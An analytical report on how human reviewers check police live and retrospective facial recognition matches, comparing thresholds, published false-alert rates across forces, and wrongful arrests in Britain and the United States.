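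A single reviewer could do about as well as two by being stricter. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, a reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of correct alerts and half of false ones could demand a closer likeness and accept 16 of the 20 correct alerts and 27 of the 80 false ones. Two reviewers who find the same faces difficult would get the same result as this stricter reviewer, but with twice the staff. Two independent reviewers would do slightly better. They would make 16 correct stops and 20 wrongful ones, whereas a single reviewer strict enough to make only 20 wrongful stops would make 15 correct ones. The case for a second reviewer is therefore mostly practical, because a force can more easily require two people to agree than change how close a likeness one person demands.

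Reviewers also hear each other's opinions, which makes their answers more alike. In the experiments on suggestion, people accepted more false matches when they thought another person had already declared a match. Street officers at Romford never overruled a decision by staff in the van to stop someone, so a formal rule that both groups must agree would not have prevented any of those stops.

Averaging separate ratings, which reflect how sure each person is, seems to help more than selecting better reviewers. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a 2018 study, found that choosing people by their test scores brought "surprisingly modest" gains in accuracy, and that combining team members' decisions improved accuracy further. Carragher and Hancock repeated their experiment with 83 people who took the test once a week for three weeks. In the first week, individuals correctly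 rejected an average of 77 per cent of the pairs showing different people. Averaging three people's ratings raised this to 85 per cent, while averaging one person's ratings from all three weeks raised it only to 80 per cent. Asking a colleague to check a match therefore helps more than asking the same officer to look again.

The model also has fixed values for h and f, but they can change during a shift. When people did the test three times in one sitting, which took 23 minutes on average, they accepted 21 per cent of the false matches in the first round and about 31 per cent in the last. They also accepted more true matches. Some of this drift towards answering "same person" may have come from seeing the same faces repeatedly, which wouldn't happen to an adjudicator. The weekly group drifted much less.

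### A higher threshold compared with a human check

A force can also reduce false alerts before anyone reviews them, by raising the threshold. The London trials allow a rough comparison of the two methods because Fussey and Murray give similarity scores for 37 of the 42 alerts, namely all the alerts from Soho and Romford. Officers' decisions on these 37 alerts led to nine wrongful stops and eight correct ones.

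| Similarity score | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost in the crowd | Wrongful stops | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.56 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.57–0.58 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.59–0.60 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.61 or more | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A threshold of 0.61 would have left seven alerts: six of the eight confirmed matches, one alert that officers rejected, and none of the nine wrongful stops. If police had stopped all seven people without any human check, they would have made at least six correct stops and at most one wrongful one. The officers in the van, working with a threshold of 0.55, accepted between five and seven of the confirmed matches. They also accepted between six and eight of the nine people who were wrongly stopped. (The ranges reflect stops that street officers made before the van had reached a clear verdict.)

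This comparison makes the threshold look better than it is, because 0.61 was chosen after the results were known, to fall just above the highest-scoring wrongful stop at 0.60. The sample is also tiny. Even if the threshold had been set in advance, six correct stops out of six would be statistically compatible with a long-run wrongful share of nearly 40 per cent.

A fairer test is to choose the threshold using some of the days and apply it to another. On the first three of the four days with scores, no wrongful stop scored above 0.59, which would have suggested a threshold of 0.60. On the last day at Romford, that threshold would have reduced wrongful stops from five to one and correct stops from three to two.

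A higher threshold also misses correct matches. Both of the confirmed matches below 0.61 scored 0.56, among the lowest scores that could produce an alert. At 0.64, the Met's current setting, only three of the eight confirmed matches would have produced an alert, though the force's present software may score the same faces differently. These misses leave no record, unlike an officer's rejection of an alert.

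On the figures from Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that made false matches a hundred times rarer would reduce wrongful stops about fortyfold. The reduction is less than a hundredfold because the false alerts that remain are harder to spot. To match it through better reviewing, a reviewer who accepts half of all false alerts would have to accept only one in 80, which is beyond any plausible improvement.

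### Correct alerts that reviewers reject

0.9 is probably too high a value for h in the London trials. Of the eight people whom police confirmed were on the watchlist, officers in the van had rejected one, at Romford, before street officers stopped the person anyway. The officers in the van were still undecided about two others when street officers acted, and were leaning towards rejecting one of them, in Soho, because of an apparent age difference.

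That puts h between 63 and 88 per cent. Even the higher figure assumes that none of the 16 people whom officers let go was on the watchlist. Some of those rejections were surely right, such as the two in which the software had matched people of different sexes. Others are less certain. Fussey and Murray noted in their log that the watchlist image was older than the camera image for two of the alerts rejected in Soho on the day of the near miss. The same kind of doubt had nearly led officers to reject the day's only confirmed match.

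A low h would also help explain why letting either reviewer trigger a stop worked better at Romford than the model suggests, because a first reviewer who often rejects correct alerts leaves more of them for the second to find. Street officers made the final decision on five stops that day. Two were correct, and the other three were of innocent people, including the schoolboy. In the model, letting a second reviewer trigger stops adds about 20 wrongful stops and two correct ones, so only one in 12 of the extra stops is correct. Five stops are too few to show that a low h was the reason for the difference.

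### How much the check matters when most alerts are correct

In the Met's current deployments, p, the share of alerts that are correct, seems to be far higher than in the trials. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's public log, lists about 2,900 alerts up to mid-October, all at a threshold of 0.64, and records 17 as false. That makes more than 99 per cent of alerts correct, although this count depends partly on officers' own verdicts.

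With these numbers, a reviewer with the illustrative values would prevent eight or nine wrongful stops and reject nearly 290 correct alerts. Reviewers would have to accept about 997 of every 1,000 correct alerts to bring the number of wanted people they miss down to the number of wrongful stops they prevent. An h that high is possible, because many correct alerts may be easy to confirm and an officer who knows that alerts are usually right will tend to accept them. But an officer who accepts almost every alert is also likely to accept most of the false ones.

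Recent deployments provide a little evidence about f. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met's system falsely flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025. Police did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. That puts f at 60 per cent, slightly worse than the illustrative value, though with only ten people the true figure could easily be much higher or lower. If all four avoided a stop because of an officer's judgement, the human check prevented four wrongful stops in a year.

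The value of p depends on both the software's accuracy and how many wanted people walk past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one for every 250,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces in the British Transport Police pilot. The railway system therefore made no more false matches per face scanned than the Met's. But the pilot produced no arrests directly from facial recognition, while the Met made 962 arrests following its deployments in the year the BBC describes. If few people on the railway watchlist passed the cameras, a single false match could have made up a large share of the alerts.

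A police force can't know in advance what share of alerts will be false at a new site or with a new watchlist. Good results in Croydon are therefore a weak reason to relax the check at a railway station, where that share may be higher.

### Time, distance and people lost in the crowd

In the model, police stop everyone whose alert the reviewer accepts. In the London trials, police lost four of the 26 people they tried to stop, or 15 per cent. At that rate, the 40 wrongful and 18 correct stops in the first example would fall to about 34 and 15. The share of stops that are wrongful stays the same, because wanted and innocent people are equally easy to lose in a crowd. Extra time protects passers-by only if the reviewer uses it to make a better decision.

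If a comparison takes ten seconds, a passer-by walks 14 metres in that time. When two reviewers work one after the other, the passer-by walks 28 metres before anyone radios the street team. If they work at the same time, the distance is 14 metres, and neither has to know the other's answer. The Home Office's sequential check is better suited to a port, where passengers follow a fixed route, than to a shopping street with several exits.

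Requiring two reviewers to agree also limits how many alerts a force can handle at once, since alerts arrive in clusters. On the last day at Romford, three alerts came between 15:27 and 15:31. The officers in the van were still dealing with the first when the second arrived, so a street officer with a device made the second stop, which was wrongful. At an event deployment in Kensington Park Road on 31 August 2026, the Metropolitan Police recorded 43 alerts, an average of one every 12 minutes. Two people could easily review that many if the alerts were evenly spaced, but a force that requires both to agree needs a rule for when one of them is busy.

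Police can also save time by sending the street team a description while the reviewer is still comparing the pictures, but in London this always led to an attempted stop. In the model, this means setting both h and f to 1, so the check rejects no correct alerts but no false ones either.

Police could avoid this by having the street team watch the person until reviewers decide, which Fussey and Murray suggest as a possibility and call "non-intrusive monitoring". Reviewers could then compare the faces more slowly, perhaps with a second person checking, without losing the passer-by. But police would need enough officers to keep several people in sight, and with p at 0.2 those officers would briefly follow 80 innocent people for every 100 alerts. Being followed for half a minute is probably less intrusive than being stopped, but the person never learns of it and so cannot complain.

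The street team also has to find the right person. In one Soho alert, the camera had caught only the man's face at the bottom of the frame, so the team in the van could not describe his clothes. Officers had to search a crowded Leicester Square a week before Christmas for a man in his twenties with blond hair, and they never found him. South Wales Police had a similar problem at rugby internationals, where many of the people they wanted to describe were wearing red jerseys. Sending the camera image to a handheld device would help, provided that officers used it to watch the person and did not act on their own as officers at Romford had.

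### Checking identity after the stop

A force that checked identity only after the stop would get the results in the table's "No check" row. In the trials, officers usually asked for an identity document and used a mobile fingerprint scanner if the person did not produce one. Someone who refused the scan could be arrested and taken to a police station for further checks.

Wrongful stops vary widely in length. The six people in the BBC's report spent less than five minutes with officers, whereas Shaun Thompson spent 30 minutes, according to the local news site SE Londoner. At the first Stratford deployment, police stopped a man because of how he had reacted to a nearby knife arch (a walk-through metal detector) and found that he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later, the software falsely matched him to someone on the watchlist, and he had to produce identification again. In the model, Thompson's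 half hour and a two-minute conversation each count as one wrongful stop.

It also counts a stop as correct whenever the person is the one in the watchlist picture, even if the police no longer have a reason to look for them. One of the eight correct matches in London, with a score of 0.69, was a person whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers let them go. Another person said that the listed offence had already been dealt with, and officers arrested them for a lesser one found on the Police National Computer. A perfect comparison of the faces would not have prevented either stop. Checking the current police record before approaching the person might have prevented them, though it would have taken a few more seconds. Updating the watchlist on the morning of the deployment would take none of the adjudicator's time.

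## How do officers' verdicts determine published false-alert rates?

The software cannot verify whether an alert was correct. An adjudicator's opinion or an identity check settles some alerts, and others are never settled. Any published false-alert rate therefore depends on officers' decisions and on how the force counts unsettled alerts.

An alert is true if the passer-by is the person in the watchlist picture, false if they are someone else, and unresolved if nobody has established which. Police statistics record officers' verdicts, which can be wrong. If an officer wrongly rejects a true alert, it may well be counted as false.

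### Five things that can happen to an alert

An officer may reject the alert on sight. If the officer accepts it, the police may lose the person in the crowd or decide not to approach them. If they stop the person, an identity check normally confirms or disproves the match, and it is the only test that does not rely on someone comparing two pictures.

Researchers and police forces count alert outcomes differently. In their evaluation of South Wales Police, Davies and Innes classed alerts as true or false according to whether the operators judged them correct. In London, Fussey and Murray counted only matches followed by a completed identity check, and called them "verified correct" or "verified incorrect" rather than true or false.

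The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines a "confirmed false alert" as one where officers engage with someone and establish that this is not the person in the watchlist image. Its official false alert rate adds these to other false alerts, so it should include alerts that officers rejected without a stop. The Metropolitan Police log and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) both divide true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", giving four columns. The Met's log does not define these categories, so the last column of this table gives their apparent meaning.

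| What happened | South Wales evaluation | Fussey and Murray | Police logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer rejects the alert on sight | False | Left out | False, unconfirmed |
| Officer accepts it but police lose the person | True | Left out | True, unconfirmed |
| Officer accepts it but nobody approaches the person | True | Left out | True, unconfirmed |
| Identity check disproves the match | True | Incorrect | False, confirmed |
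| Identity check confirms the match | True | Correct | True, confirmed |

The two Stratford deployments in London show the weakness of the South Wales rule most clearly. Officers accepted all five alerts, so the rule, taken literally, gives a false-alert rate of zero. Identity checks showed that all five were wrong, a rate of 100 per cent.

An arrest does not show that an alert was correct either. During the London trials, police arrested one wrongly matched person on an unrelated matter. That case is one of the 14 wrongful stops, but in a list of arrests it would look like a success. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) claims that nobody has been arrested "on the back of a false alert", which could mean that police arrested none of the people wrongly flagged, or only that they arrested none of them because of the mistaken match.

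### Many rates from the same 42 alerts

Officers in London rejected 16 of the 42 alerts, lost track of four people, stopped the wrong person 14 times and stopped the right person eight times. At least five different percentages can be calculated from these counts.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 42 | 33% | Alerts that led to a wrongful stop |
| 16 of 42 | 38% | Alerts that officers rejected, as in the South Wales evaluation |
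| 14 of 22 | 64% | Completed stops that were wrongful |
| 30 of 42 | 71% | Alerts that officers rejected or an identity check disproved |
| 34 of 42 | 81% | Alerts that no identity check confirmed |

Identity checks disproved 14 of the 42 alerts and confirmed eight, so at least 14 and at most 34 were false. The true share of false alerts was therefore between 33 and 81 per cent. Any narrower estimate relies on officers' opinions about people they never identified.

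The 71 per cent figure assumes that officers were right every time they rejected an alert. It also treats the alerts for the four people lost in the crowd as true by keeping them in the total. Without them, the figure would be 30 of 38, or 79 per cent. Fussey and Murray accept that it might be reasonable to assume the rejected alerts were false, but they decline to make that assumption because nobody checked.

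The 64 per cent figure accurately describes the stops, but it measures the software and the officers together. If adjudicators using the same software had rejected five more of the false alerts, nine of 17 stops (53 per cent) would have been wrongful.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) reached a higher figure of 83 per cent, listing 38 false alerts and eight true ones for the same six deployments. Its total of 46 includes the four alerts that Fussey and Murray set aside. One of those was a second alert on the same person at Romford, which Fussey and Murray class as a correct match in a footnote, so Big Brother Watch seems to have counted a true alert as false. It also describes Fussey and Murray's method as similar to its own, although they divided by the number of stops and it divides by the number of alerts.

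### Per alert or per face?

The Met's own figure of one false alert per 1,000 faces has a different denominator, the number of faces scanned. The technology news site DIGIT attributes the figure to Johanna Morley, the force's senior technologist.

Fussey and Murray describe a dispute over how to calculate the false-alert rate. Big Brother Watch said in 2018 that 98 per cent of police matches were false, apparently by comparing all the matches with the number of people whose identity officers had confirmed. The figure fits the Met's first three deployments, where 102 of 104 alerts count as false in the group's later table. Others who had evaluated the technology replied that false alerts should be compared with faces scanned, because the cameras scan many thousands of faces an hour and rarely give an alert. Fussey and Murray say that resolving the question is beyond the scope of their report.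 They object instead to the numerator, because if officers' judgement of matches is unreliable, any count of false alerts that depends on it is unreliable too.

The false-alert rate per face is the chance that a passer-by will be wrongly flagged, which is what most people in the street would want to know. The rate per alert is the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters more to the officer deciding whether to believe it.

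In February 2020, the Met's cameras at Oxford Circus scanned 8,600 faces and gave seven false alerts and one true one. The false-alert rate was 0.08 per cent of faces and 88 per cent of alerts. The gap was wider in the British Transport Police pilot, which by June had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its rate was therefore 0.0003 per cent of faces and 100 per cent of alerts.

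The Met reports the same rate per face for the year to September 2025. But *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts for that year, of which ten, or about one in 200, were false.

The false-alert rate per face, unlike the rate per alert, does not depend on how many wanted people walk past. But it varies with the length of the watchlist, and it is tiny for almost any system because few passers-by closely resemble anyone on the list.

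### What changed in South Wales?

Davies and Innes reported that operators judged 3 per cent of the software's matches accurate at the Champions League final in June 2017 and about 46 per cent by March 2018. Because these figures depend on operators' judgments, the increase could have come from better matches or from operators becoming more willing to accept them.

Figures from London show how misleading such a trend can be. Officers rejected none of the five alerts at Stratford and eight of the 14 in Soho. Under the South Wales rule, the false-alert rate would be zero at Stratford and 57 per cent in Soho. But none of the five completed stops at Stratford was correct, compared with two of the four in Soho. The software would have appeared to get much worse as officers became more sceptical, even though the stops were, if anything, getting more accurate.

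In South Wales, there is good evidence that the matches themselves changed. The software produced about ten times as many alerts at the final as at all the later events in the evaluation combined, and operators' verdicts do not affect the number of alerts. The final's exceptional crowd explains some of the difference, but the force also moved to a newer algorithm, raised the threshold and stopped relying on such poor watchlist pictures. These changes probably account for most of the rise from 3 per cent.

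The 46 per cent figure is less certain because it still measures what operators believed. The share of alerts they accepted varied widely between events, and some events had too few alerts to tell whether the matches or the operators differed. Identity checks on the accepted alerts would have helped, as would having a second group of operators judge the same pairs without knowing the first group's answers.

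Published counts for the final differ. The Verge Today's *A facial recognition program used by British police*, relaying a Guardian report, gives 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were false. That leaves 173 correct matches, or 7 per cent, which is more than twice the 78 that operators accepted according to the evaluation.

Whichever count is right, most of the force's recorded false alerts date from the final. Big Brother Watch puts the force's total by May 2023 at 2,825 false alerts out of 3,140, or 90 per cent. The group's cumulative figure for the Met, 85 per cent, also depends heavily on one event. Of the 150 false alerts behind it, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the Met was using an older algorithm.

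### What the Met counts now

In the Met's figures for the year to September 2025, four of the ten people wrongly flagged were never stopped. Nobody can have checked their identity in the street, so these four alerts presumably entered the count because someone compared the pictures and decided they did not match. The Met was therefore counting at least some rejected alerts as false.

The 2026 log is harder to interpret. Its rows up to 16 October add up to about 2,880 alerts from 295 deployments and roughly 4.65 million faces. It lists 17 alerts as false and confirmed, or 0.6 per cent of alerts and 0.0004 per cent of faces. Another 49 are listed as true but unconfirmed. If all 49 were false, 2.3 per cent of alerts would be false.

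The column for false and unconfirmed alerts contains only zeros. If the Met uses "confirmed" as the College of Policing does, officers rejected no alerts on sight and approached all 17 people whom the software wrongly flagged. Adjudication would then have prevented no wrongful stops in more than nine months, whereas four of ten people avoided one the year before, at the same threshold. Such a sharp change seems unlikely. The force may instead be recording rejected alerts as "confirmed" or under another heading. Either way, the log cannot be used to measure how many false alerts adjudicators catch.

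The alerts recorded as true are also open to some doubt. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people in London trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and the group says the Met sometimes recorded these alerts as true without further verification. This was in 2023 or earlier, and the group opposes the technology, but the current log does not rule out the practice.

At eight event deployments in west London on 30 and 31 August 2026, the Met recorded 221 alerts and classed all but two as true and confirmed. About 76 ended in "no action". Many of those may have been correct alerts on people who were obeying a court's conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. But "no action" could equally describe someone officers accepted as a match but never spoke to.

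The log also contains clerical errors. At least 13 alerts have no verdict, including all seven from Bromley on 29 September. At least seven of the 13 led to arrests, so most were probably true, but 13 is large compared with the total of 17 false alerts. The log also gives a false alert rate of 0.00008 per cent for a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October. There was one false alert among 12,308 faces, so the rate should be 0.008 per cent, a hundred times higher.

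The small number of false alerts makes it hard to tell whether they affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC quotes the Met as replying that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. With only ten false alerts, reclassifying two or three more from "true, unconfirmed" to "false" could noticeably change the ethnic proportions.

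These problems do not cast serious doubt on the improvement since the early deployments. Even if every alert in the 2026 log had been false, the cameras would have wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent of faces, less than the 0.08 per cent at Oxford Circus in 2020. Counting rules cannot explain that difference, so the likely explanations are better software and a higher threshold. The size of the improvement is less clear. South West Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, but the 2020 figure appears to be based on the eight alerts from that one day at Oxford Circus.

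### Western Australia's nine incorrect alerts

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition between 22 June and 31 October 2026, at 100 deployments in 43 places. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine "incorrect alerts". The force gives the error rate per face, 0.00065 per cent; the rate per alert is 3.1 per cent.

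The trial followed the Met's model closely. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the force planned to use an algorithm that the Met also uses, and to have trained officers judge each alert before approaching anyone. Neither document defines an incorrect alert. Officers may have stopped someone and checked their identity in all nine cases, or they may have rejected some of the alerts on sight.

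The published results do not account for every alert. The force lists 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to, ten people identified for welfare checks, and the nine incorrect alerts. These total 287, so at least five of the 292 alerts are missing, and more if some of the sex offenders were also among those arrested. The five could be alerts for people who were lost in the crowd or whom officers chose not to approach, or alerts that officers rejected. If all five were false, the false-alert rate per alert would be 4.8 per cent.

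An alert in Western Australia was about five times as likely to be false as one in the Met's 2026 log, if both forces' verdicts are right. Most of that difference comes from how often the cameras gave alerts, and has little to do with mistakes by the software. The Met's cameras gave an alert for about one face in 1,600, compared with one in 4,700 in Western Australia, so the Australian false alerts were a share of a much smaller total. Per face, false alerts were a little under twice as common in Western Australia, and that difference could be due to chance because there were only nine false alerts in one place and 17 in the other.

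### What a force would have to publish

At a minimum, a force would have to publish how many alerts ended in each of the five ways, and how many led to a stop in which officers could not establish the person's identity. Each alert should appear once, so that the columns add up to the total. For the London trials, the entry would be 16 rejected on sight, four accepted but lost, none accepted and left alone, 14 disproved and eight confirmed. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they needed and see how much it depended on officers' opinions.

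The force would also have to explain what it accepts as confirmation, since a fingerprint match is much stronger evidence than an officer's second look at the picture. It would need a rule for alerts on which officers disagreed, because street teams in London sometimes overruled the adjudicators in the van. It should list arrests unrelated to the watchlist entry separately, so that they do not make a false alert look correct.

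To compare one deployment with another, readers need the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlist and the threshold. The Met publishes all three, but its log omits the software version, which would help explain changes over time.

A force should also publish how often the system recognizes people on the watchlist, because it could reduce its false-alert rate to zero by setting the threshold so high that the software never gave an alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* explains that police can measure recognition only by adding known people, such as officers or staff, to a separate "blue" watchlist and counting how often they trigger an alert when they walk past. This measure does not depend on an adjudicator's opinion, because the police know in advance who is on the list. The Met used a list of this kind in its trials. The College warns forces not to focus too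 closely on raising the recognition figure, because that may produce too many false alerts.

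## What happens when the check is skipped or done badly?

The logs that British forces publish cover live alerts, but the best-documented wrongful arrests have followed retrospective searches. A false live alert usually leads to a stop, as in Shaun Thompson's case, and the identity check gives officers a chance to notice the mistake within minutes. An identity check doesn't help after a retrospective search, because the software has already linked an unknown offender to a named person, and that person's documents will only confirm the name. Only a better comparison of the faces, or other evidence, can show that the named person is not the one in the picture.

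After the trained operator's comparison, the investigating officer reviews the match together with any other evidence, according to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police wanted him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Wilding reports that Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes, but that the arresting officers were not interested in hearing this. He spent ten hours in a cell waiting for Thames Valley officers to come and question him.

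When officers showed him the picture of the burglar, he asked whether it looked anything like him. By his account, they laughed at how little it did. They released him at about two in the morning. He did not learn until a week later, after he had complained, that a retrospective facial recognition search had led to his arrest.

The search had found a custody photograph from 2021. Choudhury says police took it after someone attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture.

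Thames Valley Police acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. If so, officers did carry out the human check, but they accepted a match that, according to Choudhury, the interviewing officers found laughable.

In its reply, the force also overestimates what a fair-minded reviewer can do about biased software. DIGIT reports government-commissioned tests of the algorithm used to search the Police National Database. The false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match, was 4.0 per cent for Asian people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 0.04 per cent for white people. Given the same number of such searches for each group, a reviewer who wrongly accepts the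 same share of false matches whatever the person's ethnicity would still pass on about 100 times as many wrongly matched Asian people as white people.

Police forces knew that lower thresholds made this bias worse. Wilding found that they still lobbied to keep using lower thresholds when searching the database, because they wanted more possible matches. They argued that the risk was small because a person would make the final decision about an arrest.

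South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. The software had ranked him 32nd on its list of possible matches, so someone either picked him from far down the list or was working through it, rather than simply accepting the top match. The force apologized and said its service had not been acceptable.

South Wales police had said, in response to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, that the technology had "never resulted in a wrongful arrest" there. Computer Weekly quotes the force as also saying in that statement that there had been no false alerts for several years, which suggests that it was referring to live use. A reader could easily take the statement to cover retrospective searches too.

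### Jacksonville

In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the main police evidence against this alibi was a retrospective search that had matched a picture of the suspect to a photograph of Dillon. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which argues that the software replaced an investigation.

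The police should have treated the alibi as a reason to doubt the match. A search of a large database can turn up a close lookalike almost anywhere, so if a suspect lives hundreds of miles from the crime, that is a sign the software may have found a lookalike. Phone or bank records can often show where someone was, which a second look at the photographs cannot do.

There were other cases like Dillon's in the area. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes the arrests to police treating the software's candidates as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate.

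In January 2025, The Washington Post identified 15 American police departments that had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites the investigation as showing that officers "routinely" ignore their own rules. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of the technology. The newspaper's findings don't establish what share of arrests the practice accounts for.

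### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. In the spring of 2025, a woman with a fake military identity card had withdrawn tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the area.

According to CNN and the Fargo broadcaster WDAY, police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a retrospective search with Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, and it returned Lipps as a possible match. West Fargo police thought the evidence was too weak to seek charges. A Fargo detective then looked at her driving licence and social media pictures and wrote that, based on her facial features, body type and hair, she appeared to be the suspect.

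The new photographs of Lipps that the detective consulted could show only that she resembled the thief, which was why the software had suggested her. None of them placed her in North Dakota, though consulting them may have felt like further investigation.

US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She waited 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to Fargo. Her lawyer there obtained bank records showing that she made everyday purchases in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, around the time of the thefts. Fargo police first interviewed her in December. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody. Shorter figures cover only her time in Tennessee, and some headlines round the total up to six months.

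Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged errors in the investigation, and the department stopped using results from West Fargo's system. That removes one source of bad leads but would not prevent the same mistake with a match from another agency, because Fargo police themselves failed to check where Lipps had been.

### A second look at the same resemblance

Detectives can also ask a witness to confirm a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop more than a year earlier. A retrospective search had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police put the photograph in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had seen the theft only on the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

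The software and the contractor had both compared Williams's licence photograph with the same video, so the detective's two pieces of evidence, a computer match and an eyewitness identification, were less independent than they seemed.

A witness who saw the crime adds some information, but less than a detective might think. Suppose a suspect has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick the real offender out of a lineup 60 per cent of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the others in the lineup do, a witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt from 50 to 86 per cent.

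But facial recognition software selects people because they look like the offender. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt only from 50 to 55 per cent. The witness may be honest and have an excellent memory. (These percentages are illustrative; the true ones vary with the witness and the lineup.)

For the same reason, a second officer who compares the photographs adds little. The experiments on deference suggest that this officer may also be inclined to agree with a match that others have accepted.

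Useful corroboration must be something an innocent lookalike would be unlikely to share with the offender, such as fingerprints at the scene, possession of the stolen goods, or a phone that was there at the time of the crime. Living in the same town adds a little, and having a similar build adds almost nothing if the pictures already show it.

Detroit adopted a rule along these lines when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may not arrest someone solely on a facial recognition result, or go straight from a result to a photo lineup. They first need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. This is a better safeguard than asking someone else to compare the faces, although it will slow some investigations in which the match was right.

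### Live alerts on officers' phones in New Orleans

In New Orleans, police received live alerts that no separate reviewer had checked. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, had been running facial recognition on more than 200 cameras in the city. When someone on camera resembled a person on a watchlist, an app sent an alert with the location to officers' phones.

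City rules from 2022 allowed police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to send a still image to trained examiners at a state intelligence centre. The phone alerts bypassed those examiners. An officer could still compare the picture on the phone with the person in the street, but the same officer would then judge the match and make the stop, as happened with the handheld devices at Romford.

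The newspaper linked the alerts to dozens of arrests. Police had left these arrests out of the facial recognition reports they were required to give the city council. Without those records, nobody outside the force could work out how many alerts had been wrong or how often officers had rejected one.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, suspended the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the story appeared, until the force could be sure they complied with city law. The suspension was an administrative decision, so it did not rule out resuming them. The council later considered a proposal to permit live alerts.

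### The US immigration app

Mobile Fortify, an app on US immigration agents' phones, searches government databases and returns a possible name and immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI systems listed it as in use.

In London, officers who doubt a facial recognition alert can check a passport or use a fingerprint scan. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said American immigration officials had told his committee that they treat a match in their app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said an agent may disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner. Someone wrongly stopped in Chicago might therefore be unable to end the stop with a document that would have been enough in London.

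The app makes mistakes. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on court testimony about a woman whom agents had detained in Oregon. The agents photographed her twice, and the app returned two different names, neither of them hers. An attentive agent could have seen from the conflicting names that at least one was wrong. But agents photograph most people once, if at all, so they can't spot a wrong name by comparing results.

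The Department of Homeland Security has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that has a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration records. This defence does not address what an agent should do when a match conflicts with a birth certificate, which is when a human check would matter most.

### What the British inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, published its findings on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. It found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, not evidence that someone committed a crime. Some made too few enquiries to corroborate a match before acting on it.

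*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026. Of these, 74 per cent, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. Inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

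The findings make it harder to treat Choudhury's arrest as a one-off. Several months before these findings, the Home Office had assured Wilding that officers receive "guidance and training to minimise errors", but investigators who don't know what a result means have either missed that training or not absorbed it. However, the inspectors described failings in some cases and did not find that most investigators work this way.

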